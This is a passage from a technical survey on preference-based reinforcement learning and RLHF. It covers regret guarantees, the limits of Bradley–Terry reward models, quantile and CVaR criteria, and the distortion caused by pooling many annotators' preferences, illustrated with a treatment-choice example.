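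The paper uses an example to explain why this is needed. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the mean reward, yet it loses 90 per cent of comparisons if the judge makes no errors. The paper also shows that error-free comparisons can produce cycles, where policy A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

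The condition therefore excludes every case in which the mean and the win rate disagree. For example, it fails for steady and bold if bold's bad outcome is −20, because steady has the higher mean but bold wins more often. Xu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the judge's probability of preferring a trajectory is linear in the utility difference, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling, or if the environment is deterministic and the judge picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half. A Bradley–Terry judge can violate it when the environment is random.

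Without a simulator, the learner has to reach a state before it can compare actions there. It therefore gets an artificial reward of 1 for arriving in the chosen state and 0 everywhere else. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns to collect this reward, and on each arrival the learner tries one of the two actions. The table gives the leading terms of the guarantees for small $\varepsilon$, without constants and logarithms. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and rewards are scaled so that the best policy earns at most 1.

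| Setting | Comparisons | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| With a simulator | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| No simulator, fewer comparisons | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ |
| No simulator, fewer steps | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

These rates also require that the preferences between policies be consistent, for instance that a policy beats a much worse one at least as often as it beats a slightly worse one. Any method needs at least about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, so the first two rows are within a factor of $H^2$ of the best possible. With 100 states, 4 actions, 6 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula still gives 1.4 million comparisons. Such a bound describes how the number of comparisons grows, and real problems may need far fewer.

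The method is easy to compute if the learner can list all the states. In a small grid and in random environments with 20 states, it found better policies than Dueling Posterior Sampling with the same number of episodes. Xu and colleagues suggest that Dueling Posterior Sampling explored almost at random because its reward estimates were still poor.

### Comparing the most uncertain candidates

In Dueling RL, Pacchiano and colleagues returned to Bradley–Terry and dropped the assumption that utility adds up over steps. The learner knows $d$ features of each trajectory, and utility is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w^*$. The features may describe the trajectory as a whole, such as its highest toxicity. The best policy may then have to remember earlier steps in the episode.

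Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities and can therefore compute the expected features $\phi(\pi)$ of any policy. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner fits weights $w_t$ to all earlier answers with the logistic loss. It also works out a *confidence set*, a region around $w_t$ that contains the true weights with high probability.
2. It discards every policy that is clearly worse than some other policy for all weights in the region. The rest are candidates.
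3. From the candidates, it picks the two policies whose difference in mean utility is most uncertain.
4. It runs both, gets the judge's answer and updates the fit.

The uncertainty about the utility gap between two policies is $u=\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, where $x=\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2)$ is the difference between their expected features and the matrix $V$ adds up the feature differences of all earlier pairs. If the learner has often compared policies that differ in toxicity, $u$ is small for another such pair. Multiplying $u$ by $\gamma$ gives a margin of error for the utility gap.

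The regret bound follows in three moves. A candidate can trail the best policy by at most $\gamma u$ according to the fitted weights, or the learner would have discarded it. The fitted gap can itself be wrong by $\gamma u$, so the candidate's true shortfall is at most $2\gamma u$, where $u$ is the uncertainty between it and the best policy. The best policy is also among the candidates, and the learner chose the most uncertain pair of all, so the shortfall is at most $2\gamma$ times the uncertainty $u_t$ of the chosen pair. Finally, each comparison reduces the uncertainty of similar pairs, which limits the total over $T$ episodes:

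$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t\;\le\;\sqrt{2Td\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{TB}{\kappa d}\Big)}$$

Here $B$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, and $\kappa$ measures how flat the logistic curve can become. With one feature and pairs that always differ by 1, the uncertainty after $t$ comparisons is about $1/\sqrt{t}$. These uncertainties add up to about 19 over 100 rounds and 199 over 10,000, so a hundred times as many rounds produce only about ten times the regret.

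Since $\gamma$ grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, the total regret grows as $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible for this kind of problem. Every step of the argument relies on mean utility being linear in the expected features. A policy's CVaR depends on how its features vary together across trajectories, which the expected features do not determine.

If the learner does not know the transitions, it estimates them from counts and adds a bonus for every state and action it has rarely tried. A policy then remains a candidate if it could be best under some plausible combination of weights and transitions. The bonuses also enter the choice of the pair, so the learner seeks out unfamiliar parts of the environment as well as informative questions. The bound becomes

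$$\tilde O\big(\kappa d\sqrt T+H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdTH}+HS\sqrt{AdTH}\big)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning the judge's weights, and the others are the cost of learning the environment.

The factor $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible utility gaps, and it can be very large. If no gap exceeds 2, $\kappa$ is about 10. If gaps reach 10, like the one between steady's 5 and bold's −5, it is about 22,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a disaster is possible, because the judge rejects far worse outcomes almost every time, and the answers give little information about how much worse they are.

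Pacchiano and colleagues also define a second kind of regret, based on how often the best policy would be preferred to the ones the learner ran, and prove that it is equivalent to the first up to constant factors. They define the chance that one policy beats another as the logistic function of the gap between their means, rather than as how often its trajectories would win. With a bad outcome of −20, bold's mean is 0.7 below steady's, so this definition gives bold a 33 per cent chance of beating steady, whereas a Bradley–Terry judge who sees the trajectories picks bold 79 per cent of the time. The equivalence therefore doesn't extend to actual win rates, but the bound on mean utility doesn't depend on the equivalence.

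The main obstacle in practice is computation. Steps 2 and 3 search over all history-dependent policies, and the number of these grows faster than exponentially. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, call the algorithm computationally infeasible. They tested it on two small tasks but left it out of a test on image generation.

### Preferences that need no utility

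Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, extended these results to environments with too many states to list. Their algorithm, PbOP, doesn't assume a utility either. It learns a function that gives the probability of preferring one trajectory to another, and requires only that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. It also assumes that some policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other. Regret over $K$ episodes is the shortfall in win rate:

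$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(P(\pi^*\succ\pi_{k,i})-\tfrac12\Big)$$

In each episode, the learner fits the preference function and the transitions by least squares and builds a confidence set for each. It keeps the policies that could still be nearly optimal, runs the two it expects to be most informative, and asks for a comparison of the resulting trajectories. The method has the same structure as Dueling RL but uses general functions in place of weighted sums.

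The regret over $K$ episodes is at most $\tilde O(\mathrm{poly}(dH)\sqrt K)$, where $d$ measures how complicated the possible preference functions and transitions are. It does so largely through the *Eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which each answer could still be a surprise given the earlier ones. If preferences depend on a weighted sum of features, the Eluder dimension is close to the number of features. If they follow a curve such as the logistic function, it also grows with the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes, so large utility gaps weaken this bound too.

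Chen and colleagues call PbOP statistically efficient, which refers to the number of episodes it needs, not its computing time. Each round requires a search over all history-dependent policies, as in Dueling RL.

PbOP relies on averaging, even though its objective is not the highest mean utility. The win rate is the mean of the preference probability over pairs of trajectories, so it is linear in each policy's distribution. In the example with a bad outcome of −20, PbOP's target is the bold policy, and each episode of the steady policy adds 0.29 to the regret. *RA-PbRL* later replaced the average in this kind of scheme with a risk measure.

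### Borrowing algorithms from ordinary reinforcement learning

Each of these results needed its own algorithm and proof. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed that a new algorithm and proof are often unnecessary. They put an interface between the judge and an ordinary learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether earlier comparisons already determine it closely enough. If so, it returns its estimate. Otherwise, the judge compares the trajectory repeatedly with a fixed reference. The algorithm must tolerate small errors in the estimates.

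For judges whose answers depend on a hidden utility, learning from comparisons is then only slightly harder than learning from rewards. The learner also inherits the guarantees of the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm it uses, which are almost always for expected reward. A guarantee for a different criterion requires an ordinary algorithm that provides one.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for large state spaces based on the Bellman equation. The number of episodes grows with the *coverability* of the environment, the smallest factor $C$ for which a single distribution gives every state and action at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy gives it at the same step. If coverability is low, a limited amount of experience can represent what all policies would encounter. The learner needs about

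$$\frac{C\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best mean, where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward and value functions. This rate holds for a score at the end of each episode and, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the judge's consistency, for comparisons.

The algorithm chooses a reward model and a value function together, picking the pair that predicts the largest improvement over a reference policy while agreeing with the judge's answers and the Bellman equation. The usual practice is to fit the reward model first and then plan with it. The 2025 paper shows that this can fail even with optimistic planning, because a mistaken reward model may keep the agent away from the experience that would correct it, however long it runs. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which only avoided losing points, had a similar problem because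 its reward model came entirely from early answers.

The joint search takes a lot of computation because it has one optimisation inside another. For scores, a simpler version works when each action has only one possible outcome, as when a language model adds a word to its response. The value function then determines the step rewards, so the learner does not need a separate reward model.

Feedback on whole trajectories can also be far less useful than feedback on steps, because summing the step rewards may hide the structure that makes them easy to learn. The same paper constructs problems with only two steps and a reward described by $d$ parameters. A learner given the reward for each step needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but one given only the total needs a number exponential in $d$, even if it is also given all the transition probabilities.

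### The quality of the final policy

Cumulative regret counts every poor trajectory during training. That makes sense if each trajectory is a patient's treatment, but not if the learner practises first and people use only the final policy. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore bound *simple regret*, the gap in mean utility between the best policy and the one the learner finally returns.

The learner starts with $N$ recorded comparisons from a rater who may be unreliable in two ways. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater follows their own view of the reward, and $\lambda$ measures how close that view is to the truth. A consistent rater with mistaken views has a high $\beta$ and a low $\lambda$. The learner forms its initial beliefs from these comparisons, then proceeds much like Dueling Posterior Sampling. In each episode, it draws two plausible versions of the world and compares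 the best policy for each. After $K$ episodes, it returns the best policy for its most probable estimate.

For a fixed set of recorded comparisons, the simple regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2AH^3}{K}}$$

with high probability. Four times as many new episodes halve the bound. It also shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, provided that the rater is reliable. This second result depends on how well the recorded trajectories cover the states that the best policy visits, and in a large environment that may take a great many of them.

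Updating the beliefs exactly is usually too difficult, so the practical version approximates the update. Before each fit, it randomly ignores, on average, a quarter of the new answers and 40 per cent of the recorded ones, and adds noise to the initial beliefs. Two such fits replace the two random draws. On the two small control tasks, this version had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling and Dueling RL, although Dueling RL could not use the recorded comparisons. In the image test, each trajectory was the full sequence of steps by which a model turns noise into a picture. Agnihotri and colleagues show examples in which their method's pictures earned a higher learned reward than those of Dueling Posterior Sampling. They don't test whether any of the learned policies does badly in rare cases.

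### When no utility fits the answers

A hidden utility cannot explain every pattern of preferences. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of one number to each response reproduces all three majorities, so a fitted reward model must misrepresent at least one of them.

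Game theory offers a target for such cases. Imagine that two players each choose a policy, and the one whose trajectory the judge prefers wins. A *von Neumann winner* is a policy that wins at least half the time against every opponent:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\tau'\sim\pi'}\big[P(\tau\succ\tau')\big]$$

Such a policy always exists if policies may randomise. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed this target in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* for single-step choices. In the earlier cycle of three policies, where each beat the next in five of nine pairings, the winner picks one of the three at random with equal probability. Against any of them, its pick wins with probability 1/2, 5/9 or 4/9, depending on which policy it picked, and these average to 1/2.

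Xu and colleagues mentioned this target in 2020 but set it aside, because finding the winner usually meant handling exponentially many policies. Wang, Liu and Jin reduced the task to finding the equilibrium of a game between two learners with numerical rewards. Munos, Valko and colleagues applied the same target to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They trained a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then looked for the policy that no other policy beats, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They tried this on text summarisation.

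In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) observed that the game is symmetric, so one policy can play against itself. The learner samples several trajectories from its current policy and has them compared with one another. Each trajectory's reward is the share of the others that it beats, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the mean reward.

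This approach also depends on linearity, because von Neumann's theorem on the existence of a winner relies on the expected win rate being linear in each player's distribution over trajectories. The method averages wins instead of utilities. Like PbOP, it would therefore choose bold over steady with a Bradley–Terry judge, no matter how bad bold's bad outcome was.

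## What comparisons of single outcomes reveal about risk

Theorists who prove guarantees for mean utility take the utilities as given and rarely ask what they measure. In the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the mean is the right thing to maximise however widely the outcomes spread, because the utilities of a person who dislikes gambles already reflect that dislike. The policy with the highest mean utility is therefore the one the person would choose, and a designer who added a penalty for risk would count the person's caution twice. This is the best defence of the mean-utility objective, but whether it applies to PbRL depends on which questions the judge answered.

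### The expected utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person who chooses between lotteries with known probabilities. In its usual modern form, their theorem has four axioms:

1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. *Continuity*: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
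4. *Independence*: a person who prefers A to B also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above 0.

If the person's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any two lotteries $L$ and $L'$,

$$L \succcurlyeq L' \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x)\;\ge\;\sum_x L'(x)\,u(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $x$, and $\succcurlyeq$ means "is at least as good as". The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so one can set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. The person's choices between gambles then determine all the others.

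Suppose a patient's utility is 0 for death, 1 for full recovery and somewhere in between for partial recovery. To find the utility of partial recovery, a doctor asks what chance of full recovery, with death otherwise, would be as good as partial recovery for sure. The mean utility of that gamble equals the chance of full recovery, so if the patient answers 0.9, partial recovery has a utility of 0.9. Another patient who ranks the three outcomes the same way but is more willing to take risks might answer 0.5.

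The first patient now chooses between two treatments. The safe one always gives partial recovery, and the bold one gives full recovery with probability 0.8 and death otherwise. Their mean utilities are 0.9 and 0.8, so the patient prefers the safe treatment, as would a learner that maximised mean utility. A learner that maximised CVaR could serve the patient worse. If a new treatment gave full recovery with probability 0.95 and death otherwise, the patient would prefer it to the safe one, because its mean utility is 0.95. But a quarter of the worst fifth of its outcomes are deaths, so its CVaR at level 0.2 is 0.75, compared with 0.9 for the safe treatment, and the learner would withhold it.

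Expected utility theory relies on choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says that a utility function represents a person's preferences only if ranking all lotteries by their mean utility gives the same order as the person's own ranking. In PbRL, the judge compares trajectories that have already happened, each of which is a lottery with one outcome of probability 1. The judge sees that a patient recovered, but not how likely the patient was to die. These comparisons can show whether the judge's preferences are complete and transitive, but they don't test continuity or independence, the axioms needed to fix the relative sizes of the differences between utilities. A utility that only has to rank single outcomes, like the one in Wirth and colleagues' survey, needs far weaker assumptions.

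Economists have long warned against treating utility under risk and utility under certainty as the same thing. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes Savage, who in 1954 distinguished von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Arrow, who called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".

### What error-free answers leave open

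A judge who never makes a mistake will always prefer full recovery to partial recovery, and partial recovery to death. These answers fit any utility for partial recovery between 0 and 1. The safe treatment has the higher mean utility if that value is above 0.8, and the bold treatment does if it is below. A patient who values partial recovery at 0.9 and one who values it at 0.5 therefore want different treatments but give the same answer to every comparison, so more comparisons of this kind would not reveal the difference.

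If a utility function $U$ fits a set of error-free answers, then so does $f(U)$ for any increasing function $f$. A learner that maximises mean utility becomes more cautious if $f$ stretches the bottom of the scale, and more willing to take risks if $f$ stretches the top.

### The scale that errors supply

The Bradley–Terry model gets a scale out of the judge's mistakes. If the judge prefers one outcome to another with probability $p$, the utility gap between them is

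$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the first patient prefers full to partial recovery in 95 per cent of answers and partial recovery to death in 99 per cent. The utility gaps are ln 19 = 2.94 and ln 99 = 4.60. With death at 0, the fitted utilities are 4.60 for partial recovery and 7.54 for full recovery. The bold treatment has a mean utility of 0.8 × 7.54 = 6.03, against 4.60 for the safe one, so the learner chooses the bold treatment, which the patient would refuse.

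If the fitted utilities are rescaled to run from 0 for death to 1 for full recovery, partial recovery has a utility of 0.61. The learner would therefore give up a certain partial recovery for a chance of full recovery with a risk of death of up to 39 per cent, while the patient would accept at most 10 per cent. More answers of the same kind would not correct this, because the model already fits both frequencies exactly.

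The learner would prefer the safe treatment only if the gap between death and partial recovery were more than four times the gap between partial and full recovery. If the patient chooses full recovery over partial recovery 95 per cent of the time, they could choose death over partial recovery at most once in about 130,000 answers. People click the wrong button more often than that, which is why Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers.

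The fitted scale measures how easily the judge tells outcomes apart. Suppose the clinic shows the patient a clearer chart, and the patient now prefers full recovery to partial recovery in 99.9 per cent of answers. The gap between them grows to 6.91, and the rescaled utility of partial recovery drops to 0.40. The learner would then accept a 60 per cent risk of death, although the patient's view of gambles has not changed.

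### What each kind of comparison identifies

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much unlimited data of each kind can reveal about a reward function. It groups all reward functions that would produce the same data, since no learner can tell them apart. The data are good enough for a purpose, such as finding the best policy, if all the reward functions in each group give the same result.

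| What the judge compares | What the answers determine |
|---|---|
| Clips, with Bradley–Terry errors | the reward of every possible step |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors | trajectory utilities, except for a constant |
| Clips, without errors | in some environments, step rewards except for their unit; in others, little more than their order |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without errors | trajectory utilities, except for a constant and the unit |

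Clips reveal more than whole trajectories because the judge can compare single steps. With whole trajectories, as noted earlier, credit can move between steps without changing the answers. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, one can add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward of each step, and the additions cancel along the trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

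If $\Phi$ has the same value in every starting state, all trajectory utilities shift by the same amount, so this ambiguity affects neither comparisons nor mean-utility rankings.

Error-free answers don't reveal the scale of a judge's preferences, which the learner needs when outcomes depend on chance. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only an ordering. A judge who makes Bradley–Terry errors therefore gives the learner more information than a judge who makes none, because the error rate depends on the difference in utility.

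According to the table, Bradley–Terry comparisons determine more than choices between lotteries do, since they also fix the unit of utility. This assumes that the utility function in the theorems about errors, which determines how often the judge makes a mistake, is the same as the one in the theorem about lotteries, which determines which gambles the judge would take. For the patient in the example, the two functions differ, and the comparisons identify the one that determines mistakes.

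Skalse and colleagues warn that the information about scale relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". Wilson and colleagues, for example, modelled the judge with the normal curve instead of the logistic. With the same probabilities of 95 and 99 per cent, the normal curve gives gaps of 1.64 and 2.33, which put partial recovery at 0.59 instead of 0.61. If the bold treatment gave full recovery with probability 0.6, a learner using the logistic curve would choose the safe treatment, and a learner using the normal curve would choose the bold one.

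Other kinds of error contain no information about scale. Suppose the judge errs 5 per cent of the time on every pair, including death against full recovery. If a learner queries all three pairs equally often and fits the Bradley–Terry model, it places partial recovery exactly halfway between death and full recovery, however the patient values them.

### Criteria that need only the ordering

A designer who doesn't trust the fitted scale can use a criterion that doesn't depend on it. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare*, explain that a ranking by quantile stays the same under any change to the utility scale that preserves the order of outcomes, whereas a ranking by expected utility stays the same only if the change is limited to the scale's zero and unit. The table applies several criteria to the two treatments, using both the patient's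 own utilities and the fitted ones.

| Criterion | Partial recovery at 0.9 | Partial recovery at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | safe (0.9 against 0.8) | bold (0.8 against 0.61) |
| CVaR at 0.8 | safe (0.9 against 0.75) | bold (0.75 against 0.61) |
| CVaR at 0.1 | safe (0.9 against 0) | safe (0.61 against 0) |
| Quantile at 0.1 | safe | safe |
| Median | bold | bold |

Changing the scale changes which treatment scores higher on the mean and on CVaR at 0.8. It doesn't for CVaR at 0.1, but only because everyone in the worst tenth of the bold treatment's outcomes dies, so averaging has no effect. If that tenth contained several different outcomes, their spacing on the scale would matter. The same treatment scores higher on each quantile under both scales because a quantile comparison involves only one outcome from each treatment. At 0.1 it compares partial recovery with death, and at the median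 it compares partial recovery with full recovery.

In Manski and Mullahy's account, one option is riskier than another if it is more likely to fall short of low targets and less likely to fall short of high ones. Someone who maximises a low quantile will choose the safer option, while someone who maximises a high quantile will choose the riskier one. For the two treatments, the choice switches to the bold one when the quantile level, α, passes 0.2, the bold treatment's risk of death. But the designer has to pick α, because comparisons of single outcomes reveal neither α nor the spacing of utilities.

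With α = 0.1, a learner would make the same choices as the patient in this example, accepting up to a 10 per cent risk of death to turn partial recovery into full recovery. But it would accept the same risk to cure a slight limp, because a quantile doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. A patient whose utility for living with a limp was 0.999 would accept at most a 0.1 per cent risk of death to cure it.

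Quantiles can also miss clear improvements. If a second bold treatment killed 15 per cent of patients instead of 20, its quantile at 0.1 would still be death, so the two treatments would tie. Manski's solution, first proposed in 1988, is to break ties with further quantiles. At 0.18, for instance, the quantile is full recovery for the less deadly treatment but still death for the other.

The last difficulty is that, in plans with several steps, a policy with the best quantile at the start may stop being the best later on, as Gilbert and colleagues point out. Suppose 5 per cent of patients develop a complication and the rest recover fully. The quantile at 0.1 is then full recovery, whatever happens to the patients with the complication, so a plan can maximise it without treating them well. A doctor who applied the same criterion again after a complication would have reason to treat the patient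 well. Gilbert and colleagues keep to the original plan. Mean utility avoids the problem because, by the Bellman equation, a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at later steps.

### Attitudes that no step reward expresses

A designer who knew a person's true attitude to gambles might still be unable to build it into a reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers the usual case, in which a trajectory's utility is a discounted sum of step rewards and each reward depends only on the current state and action.

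Most people would take a certain \$900,000 over a 50 per cent chance of \$2,000,000, even though the gamble has the higher mean, \$1,000,000. Economists explain this with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the amount grows. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, the certain sum has a utility of 949 and the gamble has a mean utility of 707.

Now suppose that an agent can earn two instalments of \$1,000,000 by taking the same action twice in the same state. The square root of the total is 1,000 after one instalment and 1,414 after two, so the second instalment should add only 414. But the step reward depends only on the state and action, so it must be the same both times. Without discounting, the two instalments together therefore count twice as much as one.

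Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If two step-reward functions rank all possible trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, then a trajectory's total reward under one function equals its total under the other times a positive number, plus a constant. A concave transformation of the total would preserve the order but change the spacing, so no step-reward function can produce it. This excludes all the standard utility functions for risk aversion: the exponential, the quadratic, and the isoelastic family, which includes the logarithm and the square root.

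The theorem also means that, if we assume step rewards, a complete error-free ordering of all conceivable trajectories determines the spacing of utilities. But that spacing comes from how the judge trades one step against another when both are certain, so it may not reflect the judge's attitude to risk. Suppose a patient cares only about the number of healthy months. Leaving discounting aside, every healthy month must then have the same step reward. A learner that maximises mean total reward will give up five certain healthy months for a 51 per cent chance of ten, even if the patient would never take that gamble.

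Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment and so the ranking of the others matters too. If a designer already knows which fixed policy is best, some step reward will always make it optimal. But a step reward usually can't rank all policies correctly for a task with a safety limit, such as "go as fast as possible while keeping the average safety score above a threshold".

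The limitation disappears if the state records enough about the past. If the state includes the total received so far, the reward for each instalment can be the increase in the square root of that total. These increases add up to the square root of the final sum. Skalse and Abate describe a related exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way. They think it has little practical use because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to a different one.

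Language models fit this exception well. Their state is the text so far, which determines the path that led to it, so a reward model for complete responses can assign them any utilities. Learning the right utilities is still a problem, and for many robots expressing them is a problem too.

### Averaging over people

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to all of them. This adds a second average, over people, which has the same difficulty with the scale. Manski and Mullahy note that the mathematics is nearly the same in both cases. A policy's utility can vary with chance or with which member of the population is picked.

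In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a respectable argument for averaging over people. He assumed that every individual has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, that the group has one too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they give each individual the same expected utility. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Like the defence of the mean for one person, this argument requires utilities that represent choices between lotteries.

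In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether preference training achieves high average utility even if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that β multiplies the utility gap, as in B-Pref. They define *distortion* as the highest average utility achievable by any policy divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over all populations, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

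Some distortion is unavoidable if each user answers only one question. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8 per cent of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 95.2 per cent give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses the other response only 52.5 per cent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of theirs, because every user rates them equally. The answers therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.048, about five times that of any other. A learner can only guess, and if there are many responses, it will nearly always pick one other than A.

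The general lower bound on distortion is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. It is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible gap. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so a strong preference changes a user's answers by less than its size would justify. With the straight line that Novoseller and colleagues assumed, the ratio would be 1.

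Standard RLHF does worse than this bound. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most of the order of β². With a limit, distortion can grow exponentially in β. In an example with β = 10, nearly all users give response C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.1 and B a utility of 0, but 18 users in 100,000 give B a utility of 1 and A and C a utility of 0. Against C, B wins about 23 times in 100,000 and A about 21 times, because B's few supporters nearly always choose it.

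If most comparisons involve C, the reward model ranks B above A, even though users prefer A in direct comparisons. Suppose also that the reference model almost never produces C, and the limit prevents the policy from producing it much more often. The trained policy then mostly gives B, whose average utility is about 1/550 of A's. Gölz and colleagues point out that this construction requires comparisons that differ greatly from what the reference model produces. They leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the comparisons match the reference model's output. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF.

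*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the game-based method of Munos, Valko and colleagues, achieves the lower bound exactly, with or without a limit on the policy. The proof is short. The method's policy $\pi$ wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which gives

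$$0\;\le\;P(\pi\succ\pi^*)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\Big(\tfrac14\,\bar U(\pi)-\ell\,\bar U(\pi^*)\Big)$$

where $\bar U$ is average utility and $\ell$ is the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and β. Rearranging shows that $\bar U(\pi^*)/\bar U(\pi)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the lower bound. A guarantee of this kind can still be weak. At β = 10, the trained policy might achieve only a fifth of the possible average utility.

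These losses come from pooling the answers of people who disagree. Gölz and colleagues note that if a single user compared every pair many times, the Bradley–Terry model would recover that user's utilities up to a constant, and the distortion would be 1. That result also assumes the utilities reflected in the user's errors are the ones worth averaging.

### When errors track stakes

People might well make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, perhaps because they look more carefully. The patient in the example confused death with partial recovery less often than partial recovery with full recovery. If the probability of an error were a logistic function of the difference between the patient's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for the two outcomes, the learner could recover those utilities from the comparisons, up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. Neither affects a ranking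 by mean utility, so the learner would choose the same gambles as the patient.

But the assumption that errors track stakes has odd consequences when a difference is obvious yet small compared with the risk of death. The patient's utility gaps are 0.9 between death and partial recovery, and 0.1 between partial and full recovery. If the patient prefers partial recovery to death in 99 per cent of answers, errors that track these gaps would make the patient prefer full recovery to partial recovery in only 62 per cent, although full recovery is obviously better. Errors are more likely to track stakes when differences that matter about equally in a gamble are also about equally hard to see.

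The comparisons alone cannot show whether this is so. A Bradley–Terry model can fit them perfectly and still lead to the wrong treatment, as in the example. Asking the patient once to choose between the safe and the bold treatment, with the probabilities stated, would settle that case. Methods for eliciting von Neumann–Morgenstern utility therefore use questions about lotteries. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), for example, every question is a comparison between two lotteries.

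### When a risk-neutral objective is right

If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, each policy produces one trajectory from a given start. The best policy is the one with the best trajectory, so a ranking of trajectories is enough to find it. This covers many simulated robot tasks and, in principle, a language model that always gives its highest-rated response. The utility gaps between responses matter again once a developer adds a divergence penalty, because the best policy then spreads its probability over several responses according to the size of those gaps.

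Averaging also suits a judge who chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the judge chose this way. A learner that assumed expected utility did better than a more flexible one, because the extra flexibility only made learning less efficient.

Repetition is another good reason to ignore risk. Suppose the utilities of the earlier steady and bold policies are amounts of money. Bold's total is lower than steady's with probability 0.1 after one episode, about 0.02 after 100 independent episodes, and less than one in a billion after 1,000. A company that can absorb the individual losses should choose bold. The argument holds only if one party collects all the gains and bears all the losses, and no single loss ends the sequence. A hospital that gives 1,000 patients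 the bold treatment does not meet the first condition, because the 200 or so who die gain nothing from the recovery of the other 800.

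## 2023–2024: the first risk-aware objectives with guarantees

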